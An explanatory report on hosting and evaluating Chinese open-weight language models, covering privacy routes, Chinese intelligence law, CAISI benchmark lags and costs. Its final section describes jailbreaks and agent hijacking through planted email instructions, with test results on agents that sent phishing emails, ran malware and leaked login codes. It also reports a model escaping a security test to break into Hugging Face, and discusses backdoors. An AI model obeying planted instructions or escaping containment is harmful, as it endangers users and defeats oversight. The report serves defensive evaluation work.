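# Evaluating and Hosting Chinese Open-Weight Language Models

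## What an open-weight model is and what changes when a company hosts one

An open-weight language model is one that anyone can download and run. Since early 2025, Chinese companies have released many of the strongest such models, and companies in the United States and elsewhere build products on them. A company that wants to use one can send its text to the Chinese developer's service, pay another firm to run the model, or run it on its own machines. The answers to most questions about privacy, safety and control depend on which option it chooses.

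Weights are the numbers that make up a model. To produce text, the model turns a prompt into numbers, multiplies them by its weights in many successive layers, and ends with a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software around it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. After that, answering prompts does not change them. A finished model is therefore a set of files, often a very large one. Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes of memory.

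Moonshot published the weights with a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). That list does not include the training data, which developers rarely release. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, calls "open source" an imprecise shorthand for such models because their makers usually withhold the data and the training code. The state-run People's Daily likewise explains in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) that "open source" mainly means open weights when applied to AI models. A fully open-source model would come with its code, training data and weights.

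A company that has a model's weights can run the model, test it and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. If the company doesn't also have the training data, it cannot find out what the model learned from or what the developer filtered out, and it cannot rebuild the model to check the published account of its training.

### The developers and the appeal of their models

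The best-known Chinese developer is DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup that grew out of a hedge fund. In January 2025 its reasoning model R1 alarmed investors so much that the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock market history. Alibaba, the technology group that runs China's leading cloud service, makes the Qwen models. The 2025 generation, Qwen3, ranged from 0.6 billion to 235 billion weights. Moonshot AI makes Kimi and has concentrated on coding and on agents, programs in which a model uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in many steps. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models. It came out of Tsinghua University and has state entities among its investors. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it. MiniMax, which is listed on the Hong Kong stock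 market, also specialises in coding and agents.

Their licences have become looser. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) compared four of these model families and found that Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5 had standard licences that allow commercial use, modification and redistribution. Kimi K2's licence also required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model. All four developers published technical reports, but the paper lists safety evaluations only for R1 and Kimi K2, and mentions benchmark results for the other two.

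Price is a large part of the appeal. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, compares Kimi K2.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as of January 2026. Both scored 47 on an index of model performance from the firm Artificial Analysis, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. Xinhua reported that by July, Kimi K3 ranked third in Artificial Analysis's tests, behind two closed American models, and cost a third as much as one of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These are prices for the developer's API, the paid online service through which a customer's software sends prompts to the developer's servers. A company that runs the model itself pays for hardware and staff instead, and whether it saves money depends on how heavily it uses the hardware.

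The other attraction is control. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Hall recounts that commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the attack instead.

### Three routes for the same prompt

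A model's host is whoever runs it on servers they own or rent. Every download of the model includes its model-level safeguards, which are refusals the developer has trained into the weights, though further training can remove them. The host has to provide system-level safeguards, which are the filters, monitors and account checks that run around the model, because a download does not include them.

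| | Developer's API | Outside host | Own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the prompt goes | To the developer | To the host, in whichever country it keeps its servers | Nowhere outside the company's own systems |
| Who can read it | The developer | The host | The company, and possibly the owner of any rented servers |
| Who can change the model | The developer | The host | The company |
| Who supplies system-level safeguards | The developer in part, the company for the rest | The host in part, the company for the rest | The company |

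Suppose a European airline runs a customer-service chatbot on a DeepSeek model. A passenger writes that her name is misspelt on a booking and includes her passport number. The airline's software adds instructions and perhaps the booking record to her message, then sends it all to the model as one prompt.

If the airline uses DeepSeek's API, the passport number goes to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover the passenger, because it expressly excludes people who use the model through another company's application. For the users it does cover, DeepSeek (2026) states that it collects, processes and stores personal data in China, may share it with public authorities, and uses what they type to train and improve its technology. It also tells them not to submit sensitive data, such as data that reveals citizenship. In its API terms, DeepSeek (2025) makes the airline responsible for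 the passenger's data. The airline must tell her how it handles the data and must have her consent, or another legal basis, for passing it on. The terms contain no commitment about where DeepSeek processes API prompts or whether it trains on them. They place disputes under Chinese law and cap DeepSeek's liability at what the customer spent in the previous twelve months.

*DeepSeek and the China data question*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes how a European who uses DeepSeek's chatbot sends data to China with no European company in between. An airline that uses the API becomes an intermediary and takes on the legal duties of that role.

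DeepSeek also decides which model answers. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records that on 13 August the company put a new version of V4 Pro behind the unchanged name "deepseek-v4-pro". In September it retired V4 Flash and redirected requests for that model to V4.1 Flash. In October it replaced V4.1 Flash with a newer version, again under the same name. These changes were public, but an airline that had tested its chatbot in July would have had a different model in production by the autumn without changing its own code. V4 Pro stayed available after 14 September only because users had asked for it.

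In November 2026, DeepSeek introduced a safeguard that reviews a prompt and its answer and returns a refusal marker when it finds a risk. The customer has to switch it on, and DeepSeek describes it as basic.

With an outside host, the passport number goes to the host, and DeepSeek receives nothing unless the host passes it on. One such host, Doubleword, sells access to the August release of V4 Pro at its own prices, under the dated name *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*. A dated name helps an airline keep using the model it tested. But the name is still a promise by the host, which could alter the model or log every prompt, so the airline must trust the host instead of DeepSeek. Using an outside host is most worthwhile when the host answers to courts and privacy regulators that the airline can reach.

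If the airline runs the model on its own servers, the number stays in its own systems. The weights are only numerical values and cannot send it anywhere, though the software around them can connect to the outside. The number may also remain in the airline's logs, where a careless employee or an intruder could find it. In ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?*, the security researcher Oliver Simonnet warns that a company that hosts a model must also secure and maintain it.

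Whichever route the airline takes, it can use a filter to replace the passport number with a placeholder before the prompt reaches the model. If the airline uses DeepSeek's own API, DeepSeek receives the number unless a filter replaces it.

### Where China's National Intelligence Law reaches

The law that critics cite most often against Chinese online services is the National Intelligence Law of June 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep secret what they know of it. The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) also lets intelligence agencies require organisations to help (Article 14) and lets their officers inspect files once they have the right papers (Article 16). Anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen days' detention or a criminal case (Article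 28).

It is less clear how much a company would have to hand over. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called the obligations ill-defined and open-ended. The law can also be read more narrowly. It requires help only "in accordance with the law", its penalties are for obstruction, and Article 11 describes the information that agencies should gather as concerning foreign-linked acts that endanger China's security. Most passengers' passport numbers would fall outside that description. But the law does not define "intelligence", and a Hangzhou company seems unlikely to win a dispute with the security services over the definition. China's Cybersecurity Law also requires that data stored in the country be accessible to its intelligence services, according to *Safeguarding Our Future* (2023), a summary by the US government's counterintelligence centre, NCSC. These sources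 describe what Chinese law permits and do not document a demand for anyone's prompts.

*Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), a report by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, concludes that the law covers every organisation in China, including foreign-owned ones, and could cover the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups. It also concludes that the law does not cover a foreign company outside China, even one with a Chinese subsidiary. The firm worked from an English translation and from principles of international law, so a Chinese court might interpret the law differently.

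On that reading, the law clearly applies to the developer's API. It also applies to an outside host in China, and possibly to one that is the overseas arm of a Chinese group such as Alibaba. It does not apply to the airline's own servers in Europe, although it may apply to servers at a Chinese subsidiary. Mannheimer Swartling adds that the law could be read to bind Chinese citizens wherever they live, so in theory an employee in Europe who is a Chinese citizen could receive a request, and complying with it might well break local law.

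### What stays in the weights

An airline that hosts the model itself largely avoids three risks: sending its prompts to the developer, having the model swapped without its knowledge, and losing a copy it has already downloaded. However, hosting the model doesn't change its weights, which are still exactly the ones DeepSeek trained.

A hosted model keeps the refusals it was trained to make. It may still turn down legitimate requests or help with harmful ones, so the host has to test for both and build its own filters. The model also keeps any political slant. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that a developer whose model must be legal in China has to follow Chinese content rules from the choice of training data through fine-tuning. They add that investigators have found the resulting censorship fairly easy to remove, and that many business users do not mind it. An airline's chatbot might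 never show the slant, or it might show it as soon as a passenger asks whether Taiwan is a separate country.

Hidden behaviour is the hardest of these to assess. A backdoor is behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, such as a phrase in the prompt. Meinhardt and colleagues reported that, as of December 2025, there was no verified evidence of a deliberate backdoor in an advanced AI system, but nobody can rule one out by looking through trillions of numbers. The harm a backdoor could do also depends on the system around the model. A chatbot that can only return text to the passenger has few ways to do harm, while an agent with access to email and the booking database has many, even on the airline's own servers. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on this whole system, including the agent's permissions and whether it runs in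 an isolated environment.

A host can learn what a model will do only by testing it, and two governments now run such tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, runs them for the US, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs them for Britain. Because the weights are public, both can test a Chinese model on their own machines without asking the developer. These tests measure only the weights, while a test through the developer's API also measures any filters the developer has added, so the two can give different results for the same model.

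## DeepSeek V4 Pro: how far behind the leading models it was measured to be

In April 2026 CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers and estimated that it was about eight months behind the most capable publicly available models. It performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. DeepSeek itself estimated a gap of three to six months, and one public tracker showed little more than two. The three estimates differ mostly because they are based on different tests.

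V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and can take in a million tokens at once. DeepSeek (2026) wrote in the model's technical report that V4 Pro reasoned better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and based its estimate of a three-to-six-month lag on that comparison. The report's results table suggests a smaller gap than its text does. In the table, V4 Pro scores 80.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scores 80.8%. CAISI concluded from such numbers that, on DeepSeek's data, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. It therefore compared its own estimate of an eight-month lag with a two-month lag that DeepSeek had not claimed. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, paid more attention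 to the report's text. It read the report as an admission that V4 matched models about half a year old, and found this broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead.

### CAISI's nine tests

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It compared the model with two leading American models and GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model.

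| Benchmark | What the model does | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solves hacking challenges | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixes faults in real software | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewrites a program in another language | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | Answers olympiad and research-level questions | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
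| GPQA-Diamond | Answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Solves abstract puzzles | 46% | no result | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solves competition mathematics | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Solves competition mathematics | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Solves competition mathematics | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| Overall score | | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

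V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests: FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which account for most of its deficit. CAISI gives each domain equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning in this table, counts for as much as the three mathematics tests together.

CAISI is part of the US government and was comparing American companies with a Chinese rival, so its choice of tests deserves a close look. It committed to the whole suite before seeing any results, so it could not have chosen tests by how V4 Pro scored. But the chart that contrasts DeepSeek's benchmarks with CAISI's includes only the CAISI benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged. It omits FrontierScience and the three mathematics tests, on which V4 Pro did well. Like the CAISI tests it shows, these are missing from DeepSeek's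 results table. The choice of comparison models is also odd. The main finding is that V4 Pro performs like GPT-5, yet the table includes neither GPT-5 nor another open-weight model, the comparison most needed by a company that wants to host one. The Council on Foreign Relations judged V4 to be probably the strongest Chinese model, but only narrowly, with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 close to it on most public benchmarks.

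None of the nine tests resembles ordinary office work. DeepSeek tried to measure that with 30 professional tasks in Chinese, in fields such as finance and law, graded by people who didn't know which model wrote each answer. V4 Pro won or tied 63% of its comparisons with Opus 4.6. The sample is small and DeepSeek chose the tasks, but an airline with Chinese-speaking customers might still learn more from them than from olympiad problems.

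### One scale for models and tasks

The overall scores in the last row come from item response theory (IRT), a method psychologists developed for exams. IRT estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as a question. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, which a plain average of percentages does not allow because it depends on how hard the tests are.

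In the version CAISI uses, every model i has one number for its ability, θᵢ, and every task j has one number for its difficulty, δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

If ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. The chance approaches 1 but never reaches it as ability rises above difficulty, and approaches 0 as ability falls below difficulty. This S-shaped curve is called the logistic function.

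CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests they take overlap enough to connect them. The method also lets an evaluator spot strange results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* gives the example of a model that fails easy items but passes much harder ones, which would be surprising even if its total score were ordinary.

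The scale is easier to read in odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 90% chance is odds of 9. In the formula above, the odds equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When one divides model A's odds on a task by model B's, the difficulty cancels:

odds of A / odds of B = e^(θ_A − θ_B)

So the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points correspond to a factor of ten, as in the Elo ratings of chess players:

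odds of A / odds of B = 10^(difference in points / 400)

If the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. A model 400 points stronger has ten times those odds, so it solves the task 91% of the time. The same 400 points raise a 10% chance of success to 53%, but a 90% chance only to 99%. A large difference in ability can therefore produce only a small difference in scores on an easy test.

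V4 Pro scored 199 points below Opus 4.6 and 460 below GPT-5.5. By the formula, the odds of solving a given task are 3.1 times as high for Opus 4.6 as for V4 Pro, and 14 times as high for GPT-5.5. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore have a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini were 51 points apart, and their scores have 95% confidence intervals of ±28 and ±46 points. If their errors are independent, the difference is 51 ± 54 points, so the two models may well be equally capable.

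This scale assumes that one number describes a model's ability at everything from geometry to hacking. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for NIST, CAISI's parent agency, argue that explicit statistical models make benchmarking more accurate and can yield useful estimates of how hard each item is. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, are more cautious. They simulated 18,000 conditions based on six well-known benchmarks and compared four ways of fitting IRT models. Older methods sometimes could not handle large benchmarks, and the methods that could sometimes ranked models unreliably when there were few models or when abilities were unevenly spread. Both conditions could affect CAISI's results, because 35 models is a small number compared with the students who take a school exam, and AI models tend to cluster in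 ability.

### From points to months

To convert points into months, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date. It selects the models that beat every earlier model from their own country, then fits one straight line through the American ones and another through the Chinese ones. The lag is the number of months between the date when the American line reaches 800 points, V4 Pro's score, and V4 Pro's release in April 2026.

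By a rough calculation, an error of 28 points in V4 Pro's score would change its estimated lag by about half a month in either direction. GPT-5 performed about as well as V4 Pro, so its score was near 800. GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months later and scored 1260, so the American frontier rose by about 54 points a month. The frontier trend line is also uncertain, because only a few models determine it. In its July charts, CAISI shaded the region where the true line plausibly lies, and reading the lag from the two edges of such a region gives a range of months. CAISI gives no such range for V4 Pro's eight-month lag.

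The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, calculated how long ago the best closed model had been no better than that day's best open-weight model. To allow for error, it recalculated the index on many resamples of the benchmark scores and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. By that rule the average lag was four months. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months on the same data. The 5% rule also favours models that are measured imprecisely, because a model with a wider spread of possible scores reaches 5% more easily.

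Epoch AI's intervals can be wide. Its estimate for Kimi K2.6 is 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2), which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. K2.6 isn't plausibly equal to GPT-5.5 just because its interval includes GPT-5.5's score, since resampling tends to move all the scores up or down together. For this reason, Epoch AI compares the models within each sample instead of checking whether their intervals overlap.

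A confidence interval of this kind accounts for chance in which tasks were sampled, but not for the decision to test hacking and abstract puzzles and leave out customer service. That decision can change the measured lag by more than a month or two.

### Why the choice of test matters

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed in July, shows most clearly how much the measured gap depends on the benchmark. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, to be probably the most capable open-weight model at that point. It nearly matched GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, scoring 91.4% to GPT-5.5's 95.5%. Each of those scores has a standard error of about two points, so the difference could be chance. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%, a difference about seven times its standard error.

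Part of the explanation is that some tests are saturated, meaning that most strong models answer nearly everything correctly and the scores no longer distinguish them. GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that experts answer correctly and most non-experts get wrong, was hard for earlier models. By July 2026, GLM-5.2 was half a point ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on it, although Opus 4.8 led by 19 points on PortBench. The three mathematics tests are also saturated. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that every benchmark belongs to the era in which it was made. Developers work on it until their models score near the top, and then people lose interest and build a harder one.

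Comparing the models' odds of success partly corrects for saturation. GPT-5.5 made about half as many errors as GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond, so its odds of success were about twice as high. On PortBench they were about five times as high. If a single ability explained the gap between the models, the two ratios would be the same. This is only a rough check, because averaging over easy and hard tasks distorts the ratios, but it suggests that saturation does not fully explain why the gap differs between the benchmarks.

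Another possibility is contamination, meaning that a test's questions or answers were in the training data. A contaminated model can recall answers it could not have worked out. GPQA and SWE-Bench Verified are public, and so are many web pages that discuss their contents. CAISI has not published PortBench, so developers cannot have trained on it. CAISI calls PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set "held-out and uncontaminated", but the ARC-AGI-2 set is only semi-private, and a few outside parties may have seen it. DeepSeek and Z.ai do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it for test questions.

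A developer can also tune its model to a benchmark without training on the benchmark's questions. As Cloutier and colleagues describe, the developer builds practice environments that closely resemble the benchmark's tasks and trains the model in them. The model does get better at those tasks, but the gain may not carry over to others. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and considers such tuning a plausible reason. DeepSeek argues that V4 Pro generalises well, citing two public tests with a wide range of tools, Toolathlon and MCPAtlas. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on Toolathlon, by 51.8% to 47.2%, and nearly tied with it on MCPAtlas.

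The two software tests are the best place to compare these explanations, because SWE-Bench Verified is public and PortBench is not. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench. Contamination or tuning would produce that pattern, but American models show similar ones. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified and lost to it by 17 on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% and 41% on the two tests, almost the same as V4 Pro's 74% and 44%. The tests evidently require different skills, since one involves repairing a single fault in a large program and the other involves rewriting a whole program in a new language. Both Chinese models were also far behind GPT-5.5 on the hacking challenges, even though those are public.

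PortBench is therefore good evidence that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are much weaker than GPT-5.5 at one kind of unfamiliar software work. It cannot show that either developer trained on test questions, and outsiders cannot inspect its tasks for fairness. A company can avoid both problems by writing a private test from its own work. An airline, for example, could use a few hundred old customer messages for which it knows the right answer.

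### How the set-up changes a score

DeepSeek and CAISI reported different results for the same V4 Pro weights on SWE-Bench Verified. DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro and listed Opus 4.6 at 80.8%, a virtual tie. CAISI measured 74% for V4 Pro and 79% for Opus 4.6, a 5-point lead for Opus. CAISI's score was more than 6 points lower than DeepSeek's figure for V4 Pro, but less than 2 points lower for Opus 4.6. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', and names the system prompt, scaffolding and token budget as likely causes.

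Scaffolding is the software that lets a model act as an agent. It passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. DeepSeek used its own framework, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. It allowed up to 500 steps and a context of up to 512,000 tokens. CAISI ran all models with the same general-purpose agent from Inspect, a testing toolkit, so that the results would be comparable. A developer's own scaffolding suits its model and may well show the model at its best. Shared scaffolding is fairer for a ranking, but it can disadvantage a model trained with different tools.

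CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified. The weighting counts output tokens in full, new input tokens at 23%, and all input tokens, new or repeated, at a further 2%. Repeated input grows quickly because an agent resends its history at every step. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens, reads 200,000 tokens of new text and submits 5 million input tokens in total uses 100,000 + 46,000 + 100,000 = 246,000 weighted tokens, about half its budget. A model that generates long reasoning may use up the budget before it finishes a task it could have solved.

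The wording of the prompt affects scores. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with an instruction from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, scores were 5 to 10% lower. The five models in CAISI's July table differ by less than 5 points on the same three tests, so the choice of prompt could have reversed their order.

Before relying on its own measurements, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond result, and the two scores were 90% and 90.1%. This is a sensible first step for any host, because a wrong setting can weaken a model without anyone noticing. A host that cannot match the developer's score should check its setup before blaming the model. For GLM-5.2, CAISI reproduced two results, partly because it was running a quantised version, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. Z.ai appears to serve the same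 version to its customers. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so a good score does not rule out faults that appear only when the model calls tools over hundreds of steps.

CAISI tested the preview that DeepSeek released in April, so its scores do not cover the version that DeepSeek's API has served since August.

### Eight months, six months or three

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. The individual scores make it doubtful that Chinese developers gained two months on the frontier between V4 Pro's release in April and GLM-5.2's in June. CAISI's July table has results for both models on eight benchmarks, and on seven of them the two are within about 2 points of each other. GLM-5.2 led by 7 points on the eighth, a set of hacking challenges. If GLM-5.2 had been exactly as capable as V4 Pro, its release two months later would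 have put it ten months behind, not six.

Some of the difference may be real, because small gains near the top of a test count for a lot on a scale of odds. But CAISI had also changed the tests, so the eight-month and six-month figures are not directly comparable. The July suite had 15 benchmarks, including a new one on developing software exploits, and left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had one of its worst results. Cloutier and colleagues support the six-month figure. They also found that GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months, on four recent benchmarks of agents' work.

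The lags are much shorter on indexes from Artificial Analysis, whose scores appeared in the price comparisons above. The tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds the earliest closed model with the same score on the firm's Intelligence Index. V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, a lag of 2.2 months, and GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a lag of 3.4 months. This puts GLM-5.2 further behind than V4 Pro, the reverse of what CAISI found.

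The most recent estimate is from the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses another of the firm's indexes, the Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on it, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had already reached, and the lag between them was 93 days as of 3 December. Raschka counts from the day a model's weights become public, which was 4 November for K3.1 Pro, when the lag was 64 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. CAISI's estimates of eight and six months refer to new models, so the comparable figure is the two-month lag at release, not the three-month lag in December. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) records that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, when the lag was 52 days.

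| Open-weight model | Source | Closed model with a similar score | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | CAISI | GPT-5 | About 8 months | Benchmarks in five domains, some of them not public |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 3 to 6 months | Its own results on reasoning benchmarks |
| V4 Pro | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
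| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months | 15 benchmarks, without ARC-AGI-2 |
| GLM-5.2 | Cloutier and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | Four benchmarks of agents' work |
| GLM-5.2 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December | Artificial Analysis Progress Index |

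The drop in the column of lags, from eight months in April to three in December, is not good evidence that Chinese models are catching up. On Artificial Analysis's scores alone, the lag at release was 2.2 months for V4 Pro, 3.4 for GLM-5.2 and about 2 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, with no clear trend. Even that comparison is loose, because the scores come from two of the firm's indexes. K3.1 Pro may well be closer to the frontier than V4 Pro was, since Willison noted that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had scored so high against the frontier before. Showing that it had gained six months on V4 Pro would require a CAISI-style test of K3.1 Pro with the same private benchmarks.

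Researchers also disagree about the direction of the trend. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a survey of new open models, took CAISI's V4 Pro results to mean that the gap was widening. Epoch AI also found a slight increase, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Cloutier and colleagues concluded that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era, but they measured how long open models take to match the first strong closed model of an era. Other developers work out how that model was made, partly through distillation (training on its outputs), and eventually equal it. Closed models have improved by then, so open models can match the first model of an era sooner even as the gap to the newest one grows.

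All these lags compare models that the public can use. Raschka points out that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its own estimate may be too low.

### What V4 Pro costs for the same work

For many companies, a model eight months behind the frontier is good enough if it is cheap. CAISI therefore compared V4 Pro's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after it ruled out those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. At the developers' API prices, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

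| Price per million tokens | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated (cached) input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

The result depends on the task because V4 Pro is cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini for some kinds of tokens and more expensive for others. New input costs more than twice as much, but input the model has already processed costs only a fifth as much, which helps with agents that resend a long history. Output is 23% cheaper per token, but that advantage disappears if V4 Pro writes 29% more tokens than GPT-5.4 mini to reach the same answer.

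CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved. This keeps cheap wrong answers from counting as savings, but it leaves out what a customer pays for failed attempts. CAISI also excluded PortBench, because its cost method could not yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2, because of a technical fault in GPT-5.4 mini's run. The price filter excluded Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, so a company cannot use the results to estimate how much it would save by giving up a stronger model.

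## DeepSeek R1 to GLM-5.2: refusing misuse and resisting hijacked instructions

A company that offers a language model to the public should expect attacks on the model. A user may try a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In agent hijacking, an outsider plants instructions in an email or document that the model will read while working for someone else. In September 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable to both attacks than American models. By July 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted published attacks much better, but it still did offensive hacking work when nobody described the work as malicious.

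### CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4). Of the American models, only OpenAI's gpt-oss has open weights. CAISI used 19 benchmarks and also examined the models' answers on Chinese politics.

Hijacking is possible because an agent receives its user's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in an email for an order from its user. Suppose the airline from the earlier example has an agent that sorts passengers' emails and can look up bookings. An attacker could email it an instruction to forward other passengers' details. The employee who gave the agent its task has done nothing wrong and may never see that email.

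Testers stage such attacks in simulations. In earlier experiments on an Anthropic model, CAISI used AgentDojo, a testing framework from ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack, and gives the agent tools for each. A scenario combines an ordinary task with an attacker's instructions hidden in the data, and the tester checks whether the agent follows those instructions.

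NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on the American frontier models. Hijacked agents in the simulation sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away login details. Of the other two DeepSeek models, the original R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts and the leading American model in none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

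Even a rate of 4% matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 37% success rate per attempt would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and a 4% rate would still give a 56% chance over twenty. Real attempts are not fully independent, because an email that fails once will often fail again, but an attacker can also change the wording.

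When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Ticong gives ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models.

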